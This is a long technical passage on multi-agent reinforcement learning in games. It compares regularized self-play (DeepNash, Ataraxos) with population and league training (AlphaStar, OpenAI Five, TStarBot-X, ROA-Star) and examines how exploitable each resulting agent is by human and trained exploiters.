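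A recommended measure of a population is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, this falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0 as the population grows from one policy to three. Adding a policy never raises it, because a player can always ignore the new policy. Yao and colleagues proved that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient to reduce it. New policies therefore need to cover the population's remaining weaknesses, which are difficult to identify without a reliable best response.

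Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) studied how much variety a population needs in real games. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, they argue that many games, including chess, Go and StarCraft II, are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how much equally skilled strategies beat one another in cycles. These cycles can be extremely long. If a population covers a whole cycle at one skill level, a newcomer that beats every member must be more skilled, because any strategy in the cycle would lose to some member. If the population covers only part of the cycle, the newcomer may just be an equally skilled strategy from the missing part.

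On this view, the need for variety is greatest at intermediate skill levels, where the spinning top is widest. Czarnecki and colleagues also found that many games from classical game theory do not have this shape, so lessons from small examples may not apply to real games.

### Self-play without a population

Some researchers think a population is unnecessary, because self-play can be stabilised directly. Their main tool is regularization, which penalises a policy for moving too far from a reference policy. If $\rho$ is the reference, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty and $\pi'$ is the opponent's policy, each player maximises

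$$u(\pi, \pi') - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty weakens the incentive to jump from one extreme policy to the next, so the players' policies can stabilize.

For example, the rock-heavy player from earlier chooses rock half the time and has an exploitability of 0.25. With this policy as the reference and $\alpha$ at 0.2, two learners settle at about 35% rock, 37% paper and 28% scissors, which has an exploitability of 0.066. With that new policy as the reference, they settle at one with an exploitability of 0.029. Further repetitions bring them closer to equal probabilities. The learners never face an old opponent and need to remember only the latest reference.

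DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, works this way. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues call the method regularized Nash dynamics in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They add a penalty to the reward, train by self-play until the policy settles, make that policy the new reference and repeat. DeepNash learned to arrange its 40 pieces, whose identities are hidden from the opponent, and to move them. It used no search during play and did not model its opponents.

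Magnetic mirror descent, a related method from 2023, adds a second penalty for changing the policy too much in one step:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(A)$ is the estimated value of action $A$, $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\eta$ sets the step size. Rudolph and colleagues point out that standard policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, contain similar parts. These methods usually give a bonus for randomness and limit how much each update can change the policy.

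This approach has some theoretical support. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a policy-gradient method in self-play finds policies close to a regularized equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The result applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last. A regularized equilibrium is still somewhat exploitable in the original game, as the rock-paper-scissors example shows.

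### Stratego after DeepNash

In April 2022, DeepNash played against people on the website Gravon and won 42 of the 50 games that its designers counted. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, question how much this proves. Most strong players had already left the site, and DeepNash's opponents did not know that they were playing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and attack it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

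Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, also learned by regularized self-play, without a population. It started with a strong penalty and large updates and reduced both over time. When the researchers weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first but then played less randomly, which limited further learning and often made it easy to exploit. Training cost less than $8,000, while the researchers estimated that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

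Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. These games tested robustness better than the Gravon games did, because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games and received extra money for each win or draw. Visitors to the 2025 world championship won only 2 of 40 games against Ataraxos.

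Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move, using copies of its own network to simulate both players. The search is penalized for moving away from the trained policy. The researchers found that without this penalty, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it achieved with no search. They attribute this to the search exploiting quirks of Ataraxos's own network that other opponents did not share. Training against one opponent can cause the same kind of overfitting.

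*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The agent trained by plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first on the public ladder in each of ten weeks.

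These results show that an agent can reach superhuman strength without a population. However, as with Pluribus, wins against people do not establish an upper limit on the agent's exploitability.

### Comparing the two approaches by exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues compared the approaches in five games, for which they wrote fast programs that calculate exploitability exactly. One is a version of Liar's Dice. The other four are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and a small form of the connection game Hex, all played without seeing the opponent's moves. Each of the five games has between 6 million and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc.

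They tested seven learning algorithms. PSRO and neural fictitious self-play train best responses to past play, and ESCHER is based on counterfactual regret minimization. The others were DeepNash's regularized Nash dynamics, magnetic mirror descent and two standard policy-gradient methods, PPO and PPG. For each algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds, training for 10 million steps each time. They then reran the five best settings with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs in the first stage would not inflate the results. This came to 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

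Magnetic mirror descent, PPO and PPG did best, with roughly equal results. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's method matched or came close to them in a few cases, but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game.

In the first stage, PSRO's median setting finished with an exploitability of about 0.99 or 1 in all four board games, where 1 means that a best responder wins every time. Only a tenth of its settings got below 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game. A check of magnetic mirror descent gave about 0.14 in one version of hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of hidden Hex, compared with 0.79 and 0.75 for PSRO's best tenth of settings. The two magnetic mirror descent figures are approximate and may be too low.

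PSRO did sometimes find an equilibrium in the other version of Hex. In that version, the first player has a deterministic policy that always wins, so the population needs to supply only one good response rather than a mixture.

The researchers also tried training each of PSRO's responses for much longer, but this made the results worse. The total number of steps was fixed, so PSRO probably trained fewer policies. With more total steps, it might have trained enough responses and trained each one well. In preliminary tests, every algorithm still seemed to be improving at 10 million steps.

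Poor settings may explain why policy-gradient methods had looked weak in earlier comparisons. These methods did best when the weight on randomness was between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. An agent with too little randomness is liable to fall back into the cycles of simple self-play.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only the original version of PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. They had also predicted the result, so they published all their settings and asked readers to examine how they had tuned the competing methods. Two of the nine researchers had helped develop magnetic mirror descent.

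The comparison is still strong evidence that other methods can lower exploitability without training against a growing set of best responses, and that such training may work poorly on a limited budget. But the agents produced by the winning methods could also be exploited. If there were no draws, an exploitability of 0.14 would mean that a best responder won 57% of its games. An exact solver brought the same game's exploitability below 0.001.

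## AlphaStar's league and its exploiters, 2019

In policy-space response oracles, every new policy trains to beat a mixture of the old ones. DeepMind's AlphaStar project instead gave its agents different tasks. Some trained to beat every opponent, and the others trained only to find weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, October 2019) describes this method and calls it league training. The resulting program reached the highest league of human players in StarCraft II.

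StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. Players can see enemy units only within sight of their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with around 10^26 possible actions at each step. Nobody can compute a best response in StarCraft II, and many of its strategies beat one another in cycles.

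### Starting from human play

Every agent in the league started as a copy of a policy trained to imitate people. Vinyals and colleagues trained the policy on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Without further training, it ranked above 84% of human players.

They needed this head start because trial and error rarely discovers a new strategy in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. It would have to take thousands of suitable actions by chance before the change helped it win. The researchers therefore penalised agents throughout training for moving away from the human-imitating policy. They also sometimes gave the main agents extra reward for following a build order (the sequence of first buildings and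 units) taken from a human game.

The exploiters also depended on human data. Resetting an exploiter returned it to the policy trained to imitate human players, so it could start looking for an attack as a competent player, unlike Timbers and colleagues' chess exploiter, which started untrained.

### Three kinds of agent

Twelve agents trained at the same time, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. The system periodically added a frozen copy of an agent to the league as a permanent opponent. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

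| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents and all frozen players | Main agents | All frozen players |
| When a copy joins the league | At regular intervals | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or at a time limit |
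| Reset to the human-imitating policy | Never | Every time a copy joins | With 25% probability when a copy joins |

The main agents were the ones DeepMind intended to use against people. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents, which is ordinary self-play, and 50% against frozen players of every kind. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and past main agents that they could no longer beat. If no such opponents remained, these games were also self-play.

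A main exploiter tried to beat the current main agents. Late in training, a newly reset exploiter would have lost almost every game against them and learned little. So if its chance of winning was below 20%, the system could match it against earlier copies of the main agents, favouring those close to its own level.

League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat, so they had to find weaknesses that all the saved players shared. A main exploiter could succeed by finding a mistake that only the current main agents made. No main exploiter trained against the league exploiters, so nothing in the system searched specifically for their weaknesses.

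The designers intentionally allowed exploiters to be fragile. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the research, compares an exploiter to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing flaws, not by trying to become the best player. The cannon rush is an example of a fragile strategy. A Protoss player hides defensive towers next to the opponent's base early in the game, which can win immediately against an agent that doesn't look for them but can leave the attacker far behind against one that does. An exploiter that had to be safe against everyone might reject the cannon rush, and the main agent would then never learn to defend against it.

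Once a copy of the exploiter joined the league, the main agents could practise against it. The exploiter was then reset to a policy that imitated human players, and it searched again for weaknesses in the main agents, which had begun to learn a defence. These resets made an exploiter less likely to keep refining a single attack.

Each of the league's twelve agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised processors, so the nine exploiters used three-quarters of the total. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft league, reports that a single training period for an exploiter took more than ten days at AlphaStar's number of steps.

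### Choosing opponents

In a league of hundreds of players, the equal weights of fictitious play would spend most games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues instead used prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponents according to how well the agent does against them. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of possible opponents, agent $A$ plays opponent $B$ with probability

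$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

They used two versions of the weighting function $f$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against an opponent:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p, \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x).$$

The first is the default and favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as $p$ increases. The second favours opponents at the agent's own level. AlphaStar used it for main exploiters and for struggling main agents, because an agent learns little from losing every game. With three opponents and $p = 2$, the shares of games would be as follows.

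| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal weights | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The default weighting is especially useful when a league contains one dangerous exploiter and many ordinary players. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against each of 99 opponents but only 10% against one exploiter. With equal weights, the agent would face the exploiter in 1% of games. Learning to beat it 90% of the time would raise the agent's average win rate only from 89.2% to 90%, a weak incentive. With $(1-x)^2$, the exploiter's weight is 0.81 and the other opponents' weights add up to 0.99, so the agent faces the exploiter in 45% of games. That share falls to 1% once the agent beats the exploiter as often as it beats the others, and rises again if the agent forgets how.

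Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's worst result, whereas equal weights maximise its average result. But PFSP selects only opponents already in the league, so the main agents' preparation depended on what the exploiters had found.

The researchers tested several ways of choosing opponents in a smaller setting with one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss matches, at most 10^10 training steps and no exploiters. They rated the agents with Elo, a scale on which a larger difference in ratings means a more one-sided match. To detect forgetting, they also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

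| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest agent only | 1519 | 46% |
| Past versions, equal weights | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, PFSP | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest agent, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced an agent with nearly the highest rating, but its lowest win rate against any past version averaged below 50%. Adding games chosen by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) removed most of this weakness and barely changed the rating. PFSP was only slightly better at preventing forgetting than weighting past opponents equally, but it produced a clearly stronger agent.

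### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues then added exploiters in the same reduced setting. The next table gives the main agents' Elo ratings. Its last column gives relative population performance, which compares whole leagues.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

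To compute relative population performance for leagues $A$ and $B$, the researchers first fill in a table $P$ of the probability that each player in $A$ beats each player in $B$. They then find the equilibrium of a game in which each side picks a player from its own league. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the equilibrium mixtures, the measure is league $A$'s expected score:

$$\text{RPP}(A,B) = p_A^{\top} P\, p_B.$$

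In rock-paper-scissors, with a tie counting as half a win, a league with only rock scores 0 against a league $B$ that contains all three moves, because $B$ can always play paper. A league with rock and paper can guarantee a score of 1/3 by choosing rock a third of the time and paper otherwise. A league with all three moves scores 1/2.

The jump from 6% to 62% is large, but it applies to the whole league. The best mixture may include exploiters, while DeepMind's program for each race was a single main agent that had to face every opponent by itself. The measure also covers only the players in the two leagues, so an outside opponent could do better than any of them. The graph's caption doesn't identify the opposing league, so the percentages are safest to read as a ranking.

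The Elo results are more relevant to the main agents, but the choice of test opponents may have helped the full league. The opponents included 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, as well as 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run. Main agents trained with league exploiters had practised against that type of opponent. This matters less for the 153-point gain from main exploiters, since the test group contained none. Some of the improvement could still have come from additional computation, because each exploiter was another agent to train. The caption gives a limit on steps, but it is unclear from the caption whether the three leagues used the same total.

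Human data made a bigger difference than exploiters in these tests. Agents trained without human data reached an Elo of only 149, below the 603 of the game's built-in "Elite" bot. Agents that started from the human-imitating policy but used no human data afterwards reached 1020. Adding the penalty for moving away from human play raised this to 1400, and adding the rewards for following human build orders raised it to 1540. The exploiters added another 284 points.

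This dependence on human play probably also limited what the exploiters could find. They started by imitating people, and the penalty discouraged them from straying far. They were well suited to finding attacks that a person might try, which was sensible preparation for playing people, but they could have missed attacks unlike anything in the recorded games.

### Signs of robustness within the league

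To look for evidence of robustness in the full training run as well, Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents against the same 17 strategy-following agents, which they call validation agents. These had trained separately from the league and without exploiters, each following a strategy the researchers chose by hand, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. The main agents did better against them as training continued.

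The caption of the graph for this result most likely has the winners and losers reversed. According to the caption, the graph shows the proportion of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, and this proportion rose steadily. Taken literally, that would mean the main agents were getting worse, but the caption presents the rise as proof of robustness, and the main text reports improvement.

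These opponents were new to AlphaStar, so the result is some evidence of generalisation. However, they had trained to play a chosen strategy well, not to beat AlphaStar. They were more like the unfamiliar poker players in AlphaExploitem's tests than like an attacker trained against the finished agent.

The main exploiters' results also got worse over time, which the researchers take as another sign that the main agents were becoming robust. That is plausible, but each exploiter had limited time to catch up with opponents that kept improving. The remaining weaknesses may have needed more training to find, as in the Liar's Poker tests by Dewey and colleagues. The researchers also measured performance in a tournament among all the league's players, where an exploiter that reliably beat the main agents but no other players would still do badly.

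The researchers also counted sets of three players in the tournament in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The larger number of possible sets with exploiters can't explain this difference. Even if only a tenth of the players had been main agents, the ratio of possible sets with an exploiter to those without one would have been about 1,000 to one, whereas the ratio for cycles was about 15,000 to one.

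Exploiters often beat one player and lost badly to another, as expected from their training. Newer main agents, in contrast, consistently beat older main agents and older exploiters. Accordingly, the equilibrium mixture over all players gave most of its weight to recent players. For example, one player joined the mixture when it was created on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated that player.

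This is good evidence that the main agents kept the defences they had learned, though PFSP trains for this result by repeatedly matching the agent against any old opponent that still beats it. The tournament couldn't detect a weakness that no player in the league had learned to exploit.

### AlphaStar against people

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. The matchmaking system chose AlphaStar's opponents from players who had agreed to take part, and it received no information about who they were. To make the contest fairer, DeepMind limited how quickly AlphaStar could act and made it view the map through a camera, as people do. The final version played 30 games with each race.

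| Race | Rating on Battle.net |
|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 |
| Terran | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 5,835 |

AlphaStar was rated at Grandmaster level with all three StarCraft II races, above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. It won 61 of 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

Vinyals and colleagues say that these games measured AlphaStar's strength under roughly constant conditions and did not directly measure how far people could exploit it in repeated play. Anonymity made the ratings fair, but it also prevented players from working together on an attack. Scientific American reports that players spotted AlphaStar after 50 games in an earlier round of testing, when they noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period. Replays then showed actions that would be very hard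 for a person. DeepMind ended that round early and began switching accounts, which protected the experiment but also stopped players from learning how to beat an opponent they had identified.

In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar won five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and then five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, both professionals who knew they were playing AlphaStar. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that TLO was not playing his usual race. This version could also see the whole map at once and had looser limits on its speed. In a live game on January 24, 2019, MaNa beat a prototype that had to view the map through a camera. He scouted carefully and built an army of Immortals, which overpowered AlphaStar's large force of Stalkers.

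One loss by a prototype is weak evidence about the final program, which trained in a new league. But it does show that an experienced player could work out how to counter a narrow strategy, which is what an exploiter is supposed to do. In DeepMind's October announcement, MaNa said he could still spot some of the final system's weaknesses. Dave Churchill, a researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that he thought AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

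### OpenAI Five, trained without exploiters

At about the same time, OpenAI was working on another video game, Dota 2, and invited the public to look for exploits. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the Ancient, a structure in the other team's base. Each player controls one powerful character, called a hero, while waves of weak computer-controlled units called creeps march towards the enemy.

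OpenAI had already seen people find ways to beat a self-play agent. In 2017 it built a bot for one-on-one Dota 2 that beat several top professionals, one of whom called it unbeatable. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that visitors to a tournament then played more than 1,000 games against the bot, trying to win by any means. Some got the creeps to chase them around the map until the bot's defensive tower fell. Others bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, or killed it early by landing several difficult spells in a row.

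The bot had lost to one professional earlier that week because he bought a magic wand unusually early, a purchase it had never faced in training. OpenAI added this purchase to the training games. OpenAI wrote that it could fix the newer exploits in a similar way, but that the five-player game would need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

For Dota 2, OpenAI relied on larger-scale self-play and varied training conditions, and did not train dedicated exploiters. The resulting program, OpenAI Five, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI also varied the heroes, their starting strength and the items they bought, so that the program would face a wide range of situations.

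OpenAI Five chose its past opponents in a way that resembles PFSP. Each of the $N$ past versions had a score $q_i$, and the chance $p_i$ of playing it was proportional to $e^{q_i}$. When the current agent beat a past version, that version's score changed to

$$q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i},$$

where $\eta$ was 0.01. The score stayed the same if the past version won. Dividing by $p_i$ cancels the effect of playing some versions more often than others. If the agent beats version $i$ with probability $w_i$, the average drop in its score per game against the pool is $p_i \times w_i \times \eta/(Np_i) = \eta w_i/N$. A version that the agent beats 90% of the time therefore loses score 4.5 times as fast as one that it beats 20% of the time, and the harder opponent comes up more often. But the only opponents in the pool were former versions of the agent, each of which had been trying to win in general.

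On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, in two straight games. The rules limited play to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded a few items. OpenAI (2019) then opened the program to the public from April 18 to 21, in an event called Arena, to see how far people could exploit it or otherwise beat it reliably.

During Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win for the program if people abandoned it, which happened 3,140 times. Excluding those games lowers its win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117).

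One team did better than that average, winning 10 of the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports, a gaming news site, describes these as ten wins in a row with the same strategy. The players spread out to attack along separate paths and avoided large fights. They killed the creeps that OpenAI Five needed for an effective attack on their buildings. They also used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to attack its buildings and escape, and bought items that let them destroy the Ancient quickly once it was exposed.

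A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so this was very probably a reliable exploit rather than luck. The program relied heavily on large group battles, a known strength that became much less useful against an opponent that refused to fight them. If the program's past versions also relied on large battles, they probably provided little practice against that approach.

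Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* that players had worked together to catalogue every weakness, but that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots. The ten wins don't contradict this, since the strategy took five coordinated players and considerable skill. ONE Esports quotes him as saying that the program could learn to deal with invisibility, but that its hand-written parts were a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change.

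AlphaStar won about two-thirds of its final games and OpenAI Five about 99%, but comparing these rates doesn't show whether exploiters help, because the games are different and AlphaStar's matchmaking system kept finding it strong opponents, while anyone could enter Arena. OpenAI Five faced the better test of exploitability, because people knew what they were playing, could try again and shared what they learned. But the average team played it only two or three times, and the event lasted about three days. OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring the program from competition, so players could not develop the winning strategy further and OpenAI did not show whether more training would have fixed the weakness.

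## Leagues after AlphaStar, from 2020

AlphaStar's league used 3,072 cores of Google's specialised processors, which few other groups could afford. Later researchers built smaller leagues, and several changed the exploiters to make up for the smaller budget. Some also tested their agents against opponents from outside the league. In two studies, these opponents included exploiters trained after the league had finished.

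### A smaller StarCraft league

TStarBot-X, a StarCraft II program from the technology company Tencent, began training in a copy of AlphaStar's league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The researchers trained it only for Zerg-versus-Zerg matches on a single map. Their 144 graphics processors and 13,440 processor cores generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate.

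The main agent kept improving, but its play became narrow. *TStarBot-X* reports that in several repeated runs, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, a rush of Zerglings (small, cheap ground units) or a push with Roaches (sturdier ones). The other agents in the league also built few kinds of units.

The researchers blame this on too little exploration, and their exploiters had little time to explore. AlphaStar's main exploiters reset about once a day and had time to become competitive again before the next reset. Tencent's system was too slow to give its exploiters that much training between resets, so they could hardly catch up with the main agent and fell further behind as training went on. Exploiters that cannot win do little to change how the main agent plays. Tencent's exploiters also started from a weaker policy, which lost about half its games against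 players in the Platinum league, one rank below the level of AlphaStar's imitation policy.

The choice of match-up probably contributed too, since even AlphaStar's full-sized league had produced little variety in Zerg against Zerg. In AlphaStar's published games, the researchers found that its Zerg agent used the same four kinds of unit in every match against another Zerg player. It built a few others only against Terran and Protoss.

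### Exploiters that keep their progress

The Tencent researchers added three kinds of exploiter. One kind, the specific exploiter, starts from one of six policies, each trained further on human games that feature a particular unit or tactic, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. It has less to explore because it starts out able to play in one unusual way.

An evolutionary exploiter continues training from the earlier copy of itself that does best against the current main agent. This makes it strong, but it can fill the league with similar attackers. In trials, this caused sharp changes in the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning.

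An adaptive evolutionary exploiter looks for earlier copies that win between 20% and 50% of their games against the main agent, and continues from the one closest to 50%. Suppose its second copy wins more than half its games. The exploiter leaves that copy in the league for the main agent to practise against and starts a third from the human-imitating policy. By the next period, the main agent has learned to hold the second copy to 48%, while the third wins 40%, so the fourth copy continues from the second. This gives the main agent a steady supply of opponents near its own level and lets the exploiter try to improve an attack that the main agent has begun to counter.

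The researchers ran the copied league and one with more varied exploiters for a week each on the same hardware. The league with the new exploiters scored only slightly better overall, but its main agents did clearly better against the copied league's main agents. Those opponents were unfamiliar because they came from a separate run, but they hadn't trained to beat the agents they faced. The equal hardware makes this better evidence for exploiters than AlphaStar's own comparison, where the larger leagues may have used more computation. However, the specialists also brought in extra human data.

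The main agent also improved slightly with hand-written rules that taught it a few basic responses, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. It improved a lot with a penalty for moving too far from its own policy of about 12 hours earlier. DeepNash later used a similar moving reference policy without a league.

The full run lasted 57 days and used eight exploiters, all adaptive, six of which started from the specialist policies. By the end, the main agent won more than half its games against every saved player except a few of the newest exploiters. Against people, it won all 24 games against two players in the Master league and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. Each person played at least three games in a row and could adjust between them, but that left little time to work out how to exploit the agent. TStarBot-X could also see the whole map without moving a camera,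 unlike AlphaStar's final version.

### Learning the exploiter instead of the game

An earlier version of *TStarBot-X* describes a main agent overfitting to an exploiter. For a time, the main agent built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, even before seeing any aircraft. This made sense against a strong exploiter that was then walling off its base and quickly producing Mutalisks, but the defences couldn't have shot at the ground units of a person who walled off a base and attacked on the ground.

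That version also lost a game to a Master player who used Lurkers, which attack from underground and stay hidden unless the opponent has a unit that can detect them. The main agent had learned that it needed such a unit but didn't use it well. The later version added a Lurker specialist to its exploiters, along with more rules about Lurkers. The researchers don't say that the loss prompted these changes, but they are what one would expect from fixing a known weakness.

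Vinyals and colleagues had taken the declining results of AlphaStar's main exploiters as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, but the Tencent team thought that exploiters that rarely caught up were a poor use of computing power. Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league for *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) and found the same decline. They suggest that exploiters exploring freely became less likely to find an attack on a strong agent, even if weaknesses remained.

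AlphaStar's games against people support this explanation. Huang and colleagues report that Grandmasters easily beat it with uncommon strategies, including the cannon rush. In another game, described in the earlier TStarBot-X paper, AlphaStar ignored a worker that had slipped out of sight near its base and then lost to an attack with workers and defensive buildings. AlphaStar's improvement against test agents that used the cannon rush evidently did not carry over to every person who used it.

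### ROA-Star's exploiters with goals

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, built ROA-Star to keep exploiters effective late in training. AlphaStar's exploiters chose strategies without guidance, but ROA-Star gives some of its exploiters a target strategy from a human game, described by the first 20 buildings and units and some totals from the rest of the game. An exploiter keeps its target until its next reset, so it can concentrate on making that strategy work.

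ROA-Star chooses the target in two ways, and uses both for main exploiters and league exploiters. Exploitative exploiters receive strategies that already often win for the main agent. They start as copies of the current main agent and try to execute one of these strategies better, which can expose weaknesses in how the main agent controls its units. Explorative exploiters receive strategies that the main agent fails to follow even when given them as targets. They start from the human-imitating policy and look for weaknesses in the main agent's choice of strategy.

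Getting an agent to follow an unfamiliar plan required a different reward from AlphaStar's, which was based on how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the target. If the target is A, B, C, D and the agent builds A, B, D, the two differ by only one change, so the agent scores well even if the strategy depends on C. Agents learned to earn this reward by making the common units and skipping the critical ones. The explorative exploiters instead earn credit only up to the first mistake, here for A and B, and an extra training signal pushes them towards C.

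ROA-Star also trains its agents to infer what the opponent is doing out of sight. Using human games, the researchers trained a network to predict the opponent's hidden units, research and important buildings from what the player could see. The league's agents receive this network's summary of the opponent as an extra input. They also earn a reward for scouting, based on the prediction error

$$H(t) = -\sum_i y_t^{(i)} \log P_t^{(i)},$$

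where $y_t^{(i)}$ is 1 if possibility $i$ is true and 0 otherwise, and $P_t^{(i)}$ is its predicted probability. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives the largest fall in this error over the period. If scouting raises the probability given to the opponent's true plan from 25% to 80%, the error falls from 1.39 to 0.22 and the agent earns about 1.16. There is no penalty if the error rises, because prediction gets harder as a game goes on.

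This change addresses a different problem from the one the exploiters address. An exploiter can teach the main agent how to answer a cannon rush, but the agent still has to detect the towers in time. Huang and colleagues report that both changes worked as intended and that their main agent was significantly stronger than one trained in their rebuilt AlphaStar league.

### Long matches against professionals

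ROA-Star also played professionals for longer than AlphaStar had. All the games were between two Protoss players. The rankings are among professional Protoss players.

| Opponent | Ranking | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |

ROA-Star won 35 of its 65 games against professionals, or 54%. A player with an even chance in each game would do at least that well about three times in ten, so the score is consistent with ROA-Star being no stronger than these professionals. It won all 20 of its games against amateurs.

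Three matches of 20 games gave professionals more chance to find a weakness in ROA-Star than AlphaStar's anonymous games did. None of them beat ROA-Star nearly every time, so if they found a reliable exploit, they found it late or rarely used it. The totals don't show whether they won more often towards the end of a match, which would be the clearest sign that they were learning to beat it.

Huang and colleagues say that they trained ROA-Star with orders of magnitude less computing power than AlphaStar, but their figures for a single agent show a smaller difference. AlphaStar's learner processed 50,000 steps per second, about 4.5 times as many as ROA-Star's 11,000, and AlphaStar ran 16,000 games at once, about 6.7 times as many as ROA-Star's 2,400. ROA-Star used slightly more CPU cores, 4,600 compared with 4,100.

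### Drone racing with a fixed league

A league can provide varied opponents without exploiters. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to race small drones against several opponents. For 75% of training, the opponents were past versions of the same policy, with recent versions more likely to be chosen. For the rest, they came from a fixed set of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly alone and ignored other drones. The other sixteen came from different stages of a run in which four agents learned together.

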